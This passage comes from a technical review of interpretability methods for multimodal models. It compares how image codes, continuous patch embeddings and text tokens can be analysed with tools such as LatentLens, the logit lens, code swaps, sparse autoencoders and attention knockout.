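The gate is also easy to weaken. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while preventing text from attending to the end-of-image token. Performance without that token came close to normal on COCO and VQAv2, and performance with all tokens available hardly changed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models still depended on the token. Models trained from scratch with VQGAN codes can therefore learn to send visual information by another route, although the test does not show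 whether that route uses many positions or a single different position.

To separate the remaining causes, researchers could run the same knockouts on models that combine the factors differently. One candidate is the model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which began as a text model and only later learned to predict image codes. If it had a narrow gate, training from scratch would not be necessary to produce one. If it had none, the result would be harder to interpret, because its tokenizer learned partly from SigLIP features and is not purely low-level. A cleaner comparison would vary only the tokenizer. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) already trains models with different tokenizers under a shared objective and compares their losses and benchmark scores. Blocking the end-of-image token in each of those models would show whether the gate depends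 on the tokenizer.

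## Can continuous patch embeddings be interpreted without a vocabulary?

A continuous patch embedding has no index number, so an analyst has to interpret the vector itself. This is easiest at the input of a model that projects raw pixels, where one matrix links every number in the vector to the patch's pixels. Deeper in the network, an analyst can sort image states into groups or compare them with text states. LatentLens, the most thoroughly tested comparison of this kind, found relevant words for about two thirds of image tokens, but only in models with a trained vision encoder.

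### Reading the filters of a linear patch projection

An analyst can display each row of $W$ in the projection $x = Wp + b$ as a small image, or filter. Suppose a greyscale patch has four pixels, the projection turns them into two numbers, and $b$ is zero:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 of $W$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Row 2 of $W$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

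Row 1 averages the brightness, and row 2 subtracts the right side's brightness from the left's. A patch with a brightness of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right becomes (0.5, 0.8), while a uniform patch of 0.5 becomes (0.5, 0). The analyst knows exactly what both numbers mean without looking at any example images.

The transformer need not use these coordinates one at a time. Its first attention layer multiplies $x$ by further matrices, and each of their rows reads some direction $u$. An analyst can trace any such direction back to the pixels:

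$$u \cdot x = (W^{\top}u)\cdot p + u \cdot b$$

In the example, the direction $u = (1, 1)$ corresponds to the pixel pattern (0.75, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25), so bright patches score higher, especially if the left side is brighter. The patch with the edge scores 1.3 and the uniform patch 0.5. If the model normalises $x$ first, the score also depends on a scaling factor that differs from patch to patch.

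The same approach works for the attention score between two patches $p_i$ and $p_j$. Leaving out normalisation, position and $b$, the score is proportional to

$$p_i^{\top}\,(W^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K W)\,p_j$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices of one attention head. The matrix in brackets has a weight for every pair of pixel values, so it shows which patterns in one patch draw attention to which patterns in another.

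The projection can also show which pixel patterns the model cannot detect. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 12B projects the 6,912 numbers in each patch to 3,840. At least 3,072 independent patterns can therefore be added to a patch without changing its embedding, apart from any effect they have through normalisation. An analyst can calculate these patterns from $W$ and check whether any would matter to a person, such as fine strokes in small print.

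Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted the main components of the filters in one of their Vision Transformers. The components look like basic patterns that could be combined to represent the fine structure of a patch. Each component combines many rows of $W$, so the individual rows may be harder to interpret.

The method requires a linear projection, so it does not work for Inkling-Small, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab that embeds 40×40-pixel patches with a nonlinear four-layer network.

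Filters also explain less after the first layer. Attention adds information from other patches in proportions that depend on the image, and the feed-forward network then transforms the result nonlinearly. A unit in layer 5 may therefore respond to one pixel pattern in one image and a different pattern in another. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* measured how quickly vectors change by comparing those at each layer with those that entered the network. In models without a vision encoder, where the inputs are easiest to trace to pixels, image vectors moved away from their inputs in much earlier layers. Text vectors behaved almost identically with or without an encoder.

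### Matching image states to words in context

Krojer and colleagues designed LatentLens for models that project a vision encoder's output into a language model. They reasoned that an image state should be closer to a word in the middle of a sentence than to a bare entry in the embedding table. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of captioned image regions, through each language model. They then stored text states from eight layers, with at most 20 examples per vocabulary entry at each layer.

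To interpret an image state, LatentLens calculates its cosine similarity to every stored text state and returns the five closest, each with its phrase. For a patch on a church tower, one match was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". Among 50 successful matches checked, the preceding words improved the interpretation in 64% and were misleading in 8%.

The study covered 15 models. Krojer and colleagues built nine of them by combining three language models with three vision encoders and training only a small network to connect them. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. For each method, GPT-5 received the image, a marked region and the five words closest to the image token's state. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one word was relevant.

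| Method | What it compares the image state with | Interpretable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | The input row of each vocabulary entry | 32% |
| Logit lens | The output row of each vocabulary entry | 24% |
| LatentLens | Text states from whole phrases | 68% |

The percentages are averages over all models and layers. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

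The logit lens does worse partly because the output rows serve to predict the next token. On an image of written words, LatentLens returned "couch", a word in the image, while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. The tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer, did not solve the problem. In the model that combined OLMo with CLIP, 34.3% of tokens were interpretable with the logit lens, 25.2% with the tuned lens and 72.3% with LatentLens.

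The embedding table fails for a different reason. Image states at the input mostly resembled text states from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16, although LatentLens could also match them to earlier layers. A vision encoder has already combined information from across the image, so its output may be more like a text state that reflects its context than a word's initial embedding. The image states also changed little afterwards. In the nine models with frozen language models, their cosine similarity to their own inputs often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while the same measure for text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

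The results varied widely among the six existing models. Averaged over layers, 86% of tokens were interpretable in Molmo-7B-D, 55–62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33–35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The last two results contradict the abstract's claim that most image tokens are interpretable in every model and layer studied. They also show that the 68% average can be far off for an individual model.

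### How strict is the test?

GPT-5 judged each token's words against a region of 3×3 patches, not just the token's own patch. A token passed if at least one of its five words was relevant to that region or to something elsewhere in the image, so it could pass even if none of them described its own patch. Words that described something elsewhere in the image made up about 11–15% of the matches.

One of the study's controls shows how easily generic words pass. Krojer and colleagues trained a version of the OLMo and CLIP model only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. The share of interpretable tokens fell by 34.2 points, to about 38%. The words that passed were mostly the same few, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", which fit many photographs. Only about 12% of tokens passed when the captioning version had barely started training. Neither figure is a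 true chance level, but giving GPT-5 the words found for a different image would provide one.

The words closest to a given token also depend on the training run. Retraining the connecting network with a different random seed hardly changed the share of interpretable tokens, but on average only 2.5 of a token's five closest words stayed the same. Many of the replacements had similar meanings, so this affects a broad interpretation ("some kind of building") less than a precise one.

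LatentLens does not use a fixed vocabulary, but it can describe only what its phrases mention. The Visual Genome phrases mostly name objects, and nouns made up 45–50% of the matches. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the share of nouns may reflect the phrases rather than the image states. A state that records the angle of an edge or the grain of a surface may have no good match.

The study also did not test whether the words LatentLens finds affect the model's output. Its results suggest that interpretable image tokens are not enough for good performance. The models with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text, had image tokens about as interpretable as the other models' but wrote much worse captions, scoring 4.3–4.5 out of 10 compared with 6.6–7.1.

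*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence for a related method. The researchers trained the connecting network of a LLaVA-style model so that its image vectors fit a sparse autoencoder whose features already had labels from text. They report improvements of 35% in removing objects and 47% in replacing them, compared with baselines that used only visual features. This suggests that editing labelled features can change how a model treats an image. But they trained the model to fit those features, so the result does not show that ordinary models use the words that LatentLens finds.

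Training can also make image states readable through the ordinary vocabulary. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, report that maps made with the logit lens often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Their remedy is an extra loss during fine-tuning. If $v$ is a word such as "cat", $A$ is the set of patches inside the cat's bounding box and $B$ is the set of all other patches, the loss is

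$$L = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s \in A}\log p(v \mid h_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B}\log\big(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\big)$$

Here $p(v \mid h_s)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives the word $v$ at patch $s$ in the last layer. The loss rewards a high probability for "cat" inside the box and a low one outside it. Sharper maps are weak evidence on their own because the training optimises them directly. The researchers report that the models also improved on tests of hallucination and of locating objects, which is better evidence.

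### Models that receive raw pixels

Krojer and colleagues also replaced their three-layer connecting network with a single matrix, and the share of interpretable tokens changed by only 0.2 points. That matrix receives the output of CLIP, which has already processed the image through many layers, so the result does not show whether a matrix that receives pixels would produce word-like vectors. Ogata and Nakashima's classifiers suggest that the vision encoder makes a large difference. They recognised a picture's subject from the average input vector far more often in Qwen3-VL, which has a vision encoder, than in Gemma 4 12B. LatentLens would probably find few relevant words at the input of Gemma 4 12B, although it might find more in later layers.

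Harwath and colleagues investigated where such layers begin. They gave Gemma 4 12B 797 photographs, each preceded by a blank text, its own caption or the captions of other photographs. They measured how much the text changed the pattern of similarities among the image states, on a scale where 1 means no change. The score stayed close to 1 until layer 12 and then fell rapidly.

They confirmed this by processing the question, picture and sound separately up to a chosen layer and merging them there, using 1,142 questions that required both a picture and a sound clip. Gemma normally answered 40.4% correctly. Its accuracy stayed near this level when the inputs were merged by layer 12, but merging them later reduced it to 25%, the level of guessing. The first 12 layers thus act like a separate vision encoder. An analyst can study the image states in these layers without worrying much about the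 prompt, whereas in later layers the same patch may have a different state for a different question.

These layers are only moderately good as a substitute for a vision encoder. Harwath and colleagues trained classifiers on the states at layer 10 and also tested how well those states clustered by category. The average score over ten image tasks was 58.4 for Gemma, 73.6 for SigLIP 2 and 70.1 for DINOv2. Gemma came close to both encoders at classifying satellite images but identified only 53.7% of pet breeds, compared with over 92% for each encoder.

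In Inkling-Small, text barely changed the image states at any layer, yet merging after layer 12 still lowered the model's accuracy from 43.8% to about 37%. The states that did change were those of the boundary tokens between the picture, the sound and the text. Harwath and colleagues infer that these tokens hold most of the combined information, much as the end-of-image token holds the summary of a picture in Chameleon. If so, special tokens can take on this role in models with continuous input too. However, the evidence comes from similarity scores, and blocking the boundary tokens would test the inference more directly.

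Researchers can also interpret continuous states by comparing them with known properties of the input. Gemma 4 12B receives sound as raw waveforms, and by layer 3 its states closely matched a standard measure of the energy in each frequency band. They matched speech sounds best at layer 8 and word identity best at layer 9. A similar analysis of images could compare each layer's states with edge directions, colours and object outlines.

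### Does the model use the patches or their arrangement?

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured what models take from an image without interpreting any single state. They calculated how well a model predicts the accompanying text in three conditions: with the real image, with its patches in random order, and with a uniform grey image. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss, then

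$$\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{grey}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{real}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{grey}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{shuffled}}}_{\text{patch contents}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{shuffled}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{real}}}_{\text{arrangement}}$$

Shuffling the patches preserves their colours and textures, and any characters that fit inside a single patch, but makes lines of text unreadable. The table gives the losses for a 323-million-parameter model trained with either a linear patch projection or a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder.

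| Image | Captions, projection | Captions, encoder | Documents, projection | Documents, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 3.29 | 3.61 | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Shuffled | 2.84 | 2.85 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Real | 2.61 | 2.12 | 1.52 | 0.92 |

The version with an encoder predicts text better than the version with a projection only when the patches are in order. When they are shuffled, the two do almost equally well. The encoder's advantage is larger for documents than for captions. The real image raised accuracy on digits in answers about documents by 27.5 percentage points with the encoder, but by only 1.7 to 3.4 points across four sizes of the projection model.

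Information from patch contents appeared within the first billion training tokens, while information from their arrangement started near zero and grew slowly. Describing patches one at a time may therefore cover most of what a model learns from images at first, but it misses much more in a fully trained model. On documents, arrangement contributed 0.53 to 0.76 in Gemma 4 12B, about ten times as much as in the researchers' own models with a projection. Explaining how Gemma reads a page requires finding out how it combines patches, which neither a filter nor a word attached to a single patch can show.

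### Adding a codebook after training

An analyst who wants discrete types to count and compare can create them from a model's hidden states by post-hoc discretisation. The simplest method is to collect states from one layer, group them by k-means clustering and treat each cluster as a vocabulary entry.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (VQLC), train an encoder, a codebook and a decoder much as one would train an image tokenizer, but to reconstruct a language model's hidden states instead of images. The language model stays unchanged. The analyst then interprets each code from the list of tokens assigned to it. The average $v$ of those tokens' encoded states represents the concept as a vector.

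To test whether the concepts matter, Yu and colleagues removed a concept's direction from the state $h$ that determines the model's answer:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

They then measured how much the model's confidence changed. When Llama-2-7B classified toxic comments, the change was 0.123 for VQLC's concepts and 0.050 for k-means clusters. In RoBERTa, an older text model, k-means did slightly better on the same task, at 0.483 compared with 0.466. VQLC needed 2.5 gigabytes of memory for 500,000 states, compared with 17.5 for k-means.

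Yu and colleagues tested only text models, where an analyst can read the tokens behind each code. With image states, the analyst would have to look at a gallery of patches instead, which has the same difficulties as it does for image codes. States in later layers also contain information from other patches, so the cause of a grouping may lie outside the patch.

A post-hoc codebook may also leave out information that determined the model's answer, whereas the codes that Chameleon receives are a complete record of its visual input. When a tokenizer rounds two features to the same code, the transformer cannot distinguish them, but if an analyst assigns two hidden states to the same code afterwards, the model still has both vectors and may process them differently.

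The summary also depends on the analyst's choice of layer, number of codes and random seed, since changing any of these can produce a different vocabulary. The model has no embedding row or output score for the vocabulary's entries, so the analyst can swap one code for another only by editing a hidden state. One way is to subtract the average original state for code $a$ and add the average for code $b$, which keeps the other details of the state. The result may be a combination that the model never produces itself.

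Unlike input codes, post-hoc codes can group a model's hidden states after it has combined information from many patches, which could be useful even for Chameleon. Its end-of-image token is the same for every picture, but clustering that token's hidden states could separate pictures of eagles from pictures of spiders.

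## Which token-level methods from text work on image codes?

All five token-level methods run on image codes with little change, because each code has an index number, like a text token. The results are harder to interpret than in text, and for several methods nobody appears to have published a test on single codes. Attention knockout and other methods that need only positions and hidden states avoid this problem, and researchers already use them on both codes and continuous patches.

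### Collecting occurrences of a code

An analyst can search for a code the same way as for a word. A Chameleon code fits into two bytes, so the codes of a million images take up about 2 gigabytes, and one pass through them finds every occurrence of code 417. The search doesn't require running the transformer. It returns image patches instead of text passages, and the analyst must look at the patches to work out what they share, since a code has no spelling that hints at its meaning.

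Because some codes are near-duplicates, the analyst has to search for whole clusters of codes and decide how similar two codes must be to count as one type. The gallery of image patches that share a code may also look incoherent, as it did for most of the codes in the game-playing agent IRIS.

An analyst can therefore use this method to find which patches a tokenizer groups together, but any name they give the group is only a guess about how the transformer uses the code. With continuous patch embeddings, the analyst has to find the most similar vectors and choose a similarity cut-off.

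### Comparing rows of the embedding table

In text, an analyst might compare single rows to see which words lie closest to "plasma". The main evidence from models with image codes concerns all the rows at once. It comes from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked whether training on images changes how a model solves problems stated only in words. They averaged all the text rows in Chameleon-7B's embedding table, averaged all the image rows, and took the direction from one average to the other:

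$$v = \frac{\mu_{\mathrm{text}} - \mu_{\mathrm{image}}}{\|\mu_{\mathrm{text}} - \mu_{\mathrm{image}}\|}$$

They then gave the model text-only problems and removed this direction from each hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a navigation task, which describes movements in words, and raised it by 5.6 points on a boolean logic task. Each task had 250 questions. None of 101 random directions matched this effect. Removing the direction across a block of early layers lowered navigation accuracy by 27.2 points in Chameleon-7B but by only 2.0 points in LLaMA-7B, a text model with a matching architecture.

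The direction clearly affects Chameleon's answers, even without an image in the prompt, but the evidence is weaker for the researchers' conclusion that the model loses spatial reasoning. The navigation questions have two possible answers, so a model that had only lost track of the movements would still guess right about half the time. In related runs, Chameleon-7B answered 41.2% correctly before any intervention, and a drop of 27.6 points would leave about 14%. In Emu3, removing a comparable direction lowered the score from 41.6% to zero. Both scores after the intervention are far below 50%, so it may have stopped the models from giving valid answers to these questions.

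The calculation from the embedding table also failed in two other models. In Emu3, the table's direction changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points, and the 41.6-point drop came from a direction calculated from hidden states. In Chameleon-30B, neither the table nor sequences of random codes gave a direction with any effect. The researchers found one only when they passed images through Chameleon's own tokenizer and averaged the hidden states of complete image-and-text sequences. When the images were photographs, removing that direction from the middle layers lowered navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% but barely changed boolean logic, which went from 55.6% to 55.2%. That direction was practically unrelated to the table's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.01.

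One possible reason is that the table contains only the vectors that enter the network, while the direction that matters may arise in later layers. Another is that the table's average weights every code equally, while an average over real sequences gives more weight to the codes the model receives most often. At most half of Chameleon's codes occurred in the large samples that Chan and colleagues examined, so the table's average may include many barely trained rows.

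Even where the table's direction has an effect, it doesn't show what single codes mean, because the average would stay the same if codes 417 and 2,001 exchanged rows.

No one seems to have compared the rows of single codes. Researchers have compared codebook vectors, but these belong to the tokenizer, and Chameleon's transformer has its own rows. An analyst could check whether codes that decode to almost the same picture also have similar rows in the transformer, which would show whether the model has learned that they are interchangeable. The frequency effect that Land and Bartolo found in text should be weaker among the codes in use, because they occur more evenly than words. The rows of unused codes could still look alike because training never moved them.

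### The logit lens at an image position

In a model that generates images, the logit lens at an image position ranks candidates for the next code, usually the one for the patch to the right. The result is a list of index numbers with probabilities, and the analyst has to interpret each index number, for example with a gallery, before learning anything about the picture from the list.

The most likely image codes tend to have low probabilities even in the model's final output. *LANTERN* (Jang, Park et al., 2024) measured these probabilities in LlamaGen and in Anole, a variant of Chameleon-7B that can generate images. On average, the most likely code had a much lower probability than the most likely token in a language model, and the ten most likely codes together had a much lower probability than the ten most likely tokens.

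With image codes, the lens may show a flat distribution even when the model has decided what the next patch shows. For example, the model may have decided on fur but spread its probability over many codes for fur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in some text tasks, the lens shows a flat distribution through the early and middle layers, and the model settles on a prediction only in the last few. In those tasks, an analyst can take a flat distribution as a sign that the model has not yet decided.

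Suppose we apply the lens at one position and, judging from galleries, the relevant codes seem to form three groups of six near-duplicates each. The table lists the codes with noticeable probability.

| Group | Probabilities of its codes | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Brown fur | 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, 0.09, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Blue sky | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Green grass | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The most likely single code is for grass, followed by two for sky, so an analyst who reads only the top three would not see fur at all. But the model gives fur a probability of 0.55, more than sky and grass combined. The grouped readout at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ is

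$$P_i^{\ell}(C) = \sum_{k \in C} p_{i,k}^{\ell}$$

where $C$ is a group of codes and $p_{i,k}^{\ell}$ is the probability that the lens gives to code $k$. Hu and colleagues calculate similar cluster scores when they train their image generator. They use clusters of equal size, which matters for the lens too, because a larger group would collect more probability even if the model had no preference.

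LANTERN provides evidence that such grouping suits real models. It speeds up image generation with a small model that proposes the next code and a large one that accepts or rejects it. If the small model gives a proposed code $\tilde{x}$ the probability $p(\tilde{x})$ and the large model gives it $q(\tilde{x})$, the usual chance of acceptance is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{q(\tilde{x})}{p(\tilde{x})}\right)$$

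LlamaGen accepted 4% of first proposals under this rule. Jang and colleagues then replaced $q(\tilde{x})$ with the sum of the large model's probabilities for $\tilde{x}$ and its nearest neighbours in the codebook, and limited how far this could distort the model's distribution. Acceptance rose to 37% with up to 1,000 codes in the sum and the loosest limit.

Adding up the probabilities of more codes always raises acceptance, so the researchers also tried random groups of codes. Under the original rule, each step of the large model produced an average of 1.20 codes. At the same limit on distortion, random groups raised this to 1.26 and groups of neighbours to 2.09. LlamaGen therefore spreads much of its probability over codes with similar codebook vectors.

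Very large groups, however, reduce image quality. A group of a thousand codes covers about 6% of LlamaGen's codebook and may contain patches that look quite different. In the loosest setting, FID rose from 15.22 to 18.76, so the codes were not fully interchangeable. With at most 100 codes per group, acceptance still reached 26%, which suggests that smaller groups would keep much of the benefit.

All of this evidence concerns the final output. Nobody appears to have published a logit lens that reads out image codes from the intermediate layers of Chameleon, Emu3 or LlamaGen. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) mentions applying the lens to unified models such as Chameleon only as a possibility. A first test could measure, layer by layer, how much probability falls on the cluster that contains the correct next code, with random clusters of the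 same size as a baseline.

The lens can also rank words at Chameleon's image positions, because the model's output vocabulary contains both words and codes. Wu and colleagues did this and found that the words matched the image's caption better than they matched individual patches, but they did not compare words with codes. On Chinese text, they tested whether Llama-3 gives more probability to an English word or to the corresponding Chinese token. The English word was clearly more probable from layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the network. They say they skipped the equivalent test for images because the vocabulary has only text tokens. That is true of LLaVA but not of Chameleon, where an analyst could check whether "dog" outranks the codes for a dog's fur in the middle layers.

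For models with continuous patches and text-only output, the lens always returns text tokens. Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA images of a single colour and found that the lens's top token was the colour's name for up to about 20% of patches in the middle layers. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the lens returned "plate", "white" and "round" for patches of a plate from the middle layers onwards. Such examples can be misleading, since Krojer and colleagues found only 24% of image tokens interpretable with the lens, and its output often included punctuation and unrelated Chinese tokens. Still, the lens can give an analyst a readable word for a continuous patch, and a vocabulary of image codes can make its output harder to read because a list of codes contains no words.

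### Swapping one code for another

An analyst can replace a code in the input by changing just one number, then compare the model's outputs, as with the words "plasma" and "steam" in text.

The swaps described earlier mostly tested the decoder, since the researchers swapped codes in finished grids. Jang and colleagues swapped codes while LlamaGen was generating. They replaced each code the model chose with a random one of its 100 nearest neighbours in the codebook, and the model continued from the replacement. The resulting images closely resembled those from normal generation, which suggests that the transformer, as well as the decoder, can treat neighbouring codes as nearly equivalent.

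The experiment is only a demonstration, because the researchers compared example images by eye and changed every position at once. The text prompt may also have limited how much the images changed. The experiment doesn't show what one particular swap does, or whether a model that answers questions about images would give the same answer after a swap.

No one appears to have tested how swapping a single code affects Chameleon or Emu3. The effect may be hard to measure, because a Chameleon image has 1,024 codes, while a sentence may have only ten words. Slight noise in an image can also change many of its codes, so a model that recognises noisy pictures must tolerate many individual changes. An analyst would probably have to swap all the codes in one group, such as every code for fur, and compare the effect with that of an equal number of random swaps.

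A swap can also produce a grid that the tokenizer would never create. In VQGAN, each code depends partly on the pixels around its patch, so if the picture had shown feathers instead of fur, some of the neighbouring codes would have been different too. The analyst could edit the pixels and encode the picture again, but then many codes change together and their effects are hard to separate.

A linear patch projection avoids this difficulty. If the analyst pastes feathers over one patch of a cat photograph, only that patch's vector changes, and the transformer receives exactly what it would have received from a photograph with those pixels. The edited image may still look unnatural, but the analyst can see what the original and replacement patches contain, which is harder to establish for two index numbers.

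### Labelling features with sparse autoencoders

In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two models that use image codes, Chameleon-7B and Anole-7B. Each autoencoder reconstructed the hidden states at layer 8 from a dictionary of 131,072 features, of which only about 30,000 were ever active. For comparison, they did the same with a smaller dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which receives continuous vectors from CLIP.

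For each model, one autoencoder was trained on plain text and another on web documents containing both text and images. The table gives the average number of features active at once.

| Model | Image input | Autoencoder trained on text | Autoencoder trained on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Codes | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | Codes | 62.1 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Continuous | 94.5 | 192.5 |

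Labelling features is practical only if few are active at a time. In Chameleon, the autoencoder trained on text activated almost a fifth of its dictionary, too many features for an analyst to use. In both Chameleon and Anole, the text-trained autoencoders also reconstructed the hidden states worse than replacing them with zeros would have. The autoencoders trained on both text and images worked much better in all three models.

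Lou and colleagues attribute the failure in Chameleon to image tokens that the autoencoder had not seen in training. This cannot fully explain the number of active features, because the text-trained autoencoder for Anole, a variant of the same model, activated only 62.1. Whatever the cause, a dictionary of features learned from text does not transfer to image codes, even though Chameleon's vocabulary includes both text tokens and image codes.

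Continuous inputs have a milder form of the same problem. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) started with autoencoders from a language model and continued training them on the same model after it had learned to process images. Training only on text positions kept the features close to the originals. Including image positions moved early-layer features further away, so their labels from the text model might no longer fit. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the projected image vectors and the language model's own states.

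Lou and colleagues did not label features by the codes that activate them. Instead, they scored how well each feature connects images with text. They took the five text positions and the five image positions where a feature was most active, paired them by rank, and averaged the cosine similarity of their hidden states:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \cos(t_i, v_i)$$

Here $t_i$ and $v_i$ are the states at the text and image positions. A training example's score is the sum of $\omega$ over its active features. When the researchers fine-tuned Chameleon on the highest-scoring 10% of a dataset, it reached 54.23 on a test of image understanding, 25% higher than after training on the full dataset. The features can therefore help select training data even if no one knows what they mean.

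The researchers also used the features to locate important parts of an image. When they kept only the quarter of patches with the most active features, ImageNet classification accuracy stayed close to 70%, far above the result for randomly chosen patches. In one example with a dog, nearly all the remaining patches showed the dog. However, the researchers do not say which model they used, so it may have been the one with continuous inputs. Another limitation is that counting active features locates the object but does not show what any one feature represents.

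Labelling features by the image codes that activate them is untested, although suitable autoencoders exist. With text, an analyst can give a language model a list of the activating tokens, but a list of image codes such as "417, 2,001, 6,530" contains no clue about the picture. The analyst would have to replace the codes with image patches, which a person or a multimodal model could then describe. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024) takes a similar approach with continuous inputs, using a dictionary of 131,072 features at layer 25 of a LLaVA-NeXT model.

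The codes could still help identify features that merely repeat the input. An analyst could apply the rule that Cho and colleagues used to find single-word features in text, counting near-duplicate codes as variants of one word. If many features in the first layers met this rule, the model would probably be treating those codes, or their clusters, as units. By layer 8, however, a feature may be active at one patch because of another patch.

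### Methods that need only positions and hidden states

Attention knockout and activation patching do not depend on what the tokens mean. Serra and colleagues could therefore apply the same procedures to Chameleon and LLaVA and compare the results directly.

Attention maps can also be read without interpreting any code. *Understand Before You Generate* (2025) plotted the attention of the smallest LlamaGen model while it generated images, and found that most of it went to neighbouring patches and to the category or text that the model was asked to depict. But as with Chameleon's last image code, high attention does not show that a position holds useful information.

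Directions calculated from hidden states also don't depend on the vocabulary. Besides Emu3 and Chameleon, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, which receives continuous vectors from a vision encoder. In its 8-billion-parameter version, removing a text–image direction calculated from photographs lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81.3% to 3.3% but hardly changed accuracy on a logic task. The 3.3% score has the same problem as the navigation scores, but the procedure ran on Qwen3-VL as it did on Emu3.

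Two other models in the study, Janus-Pro and BAGEL, help separate the effect of codes from the effect of learning to generate images. Both use continuous vectors for understanding images and a different kind of input for generating them. For generation, Janus-Pro uses codes, whereas BAGEL uses continuous vectors from an autoencoder without a codebook. In both models, removing a direction based on the generation input harmed navigation more than boolean logic (in Janus-Pro, by 28.7 points and 7.3 points respectively). Directions based on the understanding input had no such selective effect in either model. BAGEL shows this pattern without codes, so quantisation is probably not the cause.

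These methods can show where a model keeps information about an image and whether its answer depends on that information, but not what a particular code, such as 417, means, because they use only the position the code occupies. Searching for occurrences, comparing single rows, reading codes with the logit lens and labelling features by codes all need codes whose content the analyst can recognise. The effect of swapping one code for another can be measured for any pair, but it is informative only if the analyst knows how the two codes differ.

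In the table, "untested" means that there appears to be no published test.

| Method | Text tokens | Image codes | Continuous patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect occurrences | Exact search; passages are readable | Exact search; galleries are often incomplete or mixed | No types; only a search for similar vectors |
| Compare embedding rows | Useful, but frequency affects the result | Whole-modality average had an effect in one of three models; single codes untested | No rows; compare patch vectors or filters |
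| Logit lens | Ranks words and word fragments | Ranks next codes, which need grouping and interpretation; untested in intermediate layers | Ranks text tokens; readable for a minority of patches |
| Swap one token | Clear if both words are familiar | Neighbouring codes nearly equivalent in LlamaGen; effect of single swaps on answers untested | Replace the pixels; changes one input vector with a linear projection |
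| Label features by activating tokens | Works, with known illusions | Sparse features found in Chameleon and Anole; labelling by codes untested | Possible with galleries of patches |
| Attention knockout and patching | Work | Work | Work |
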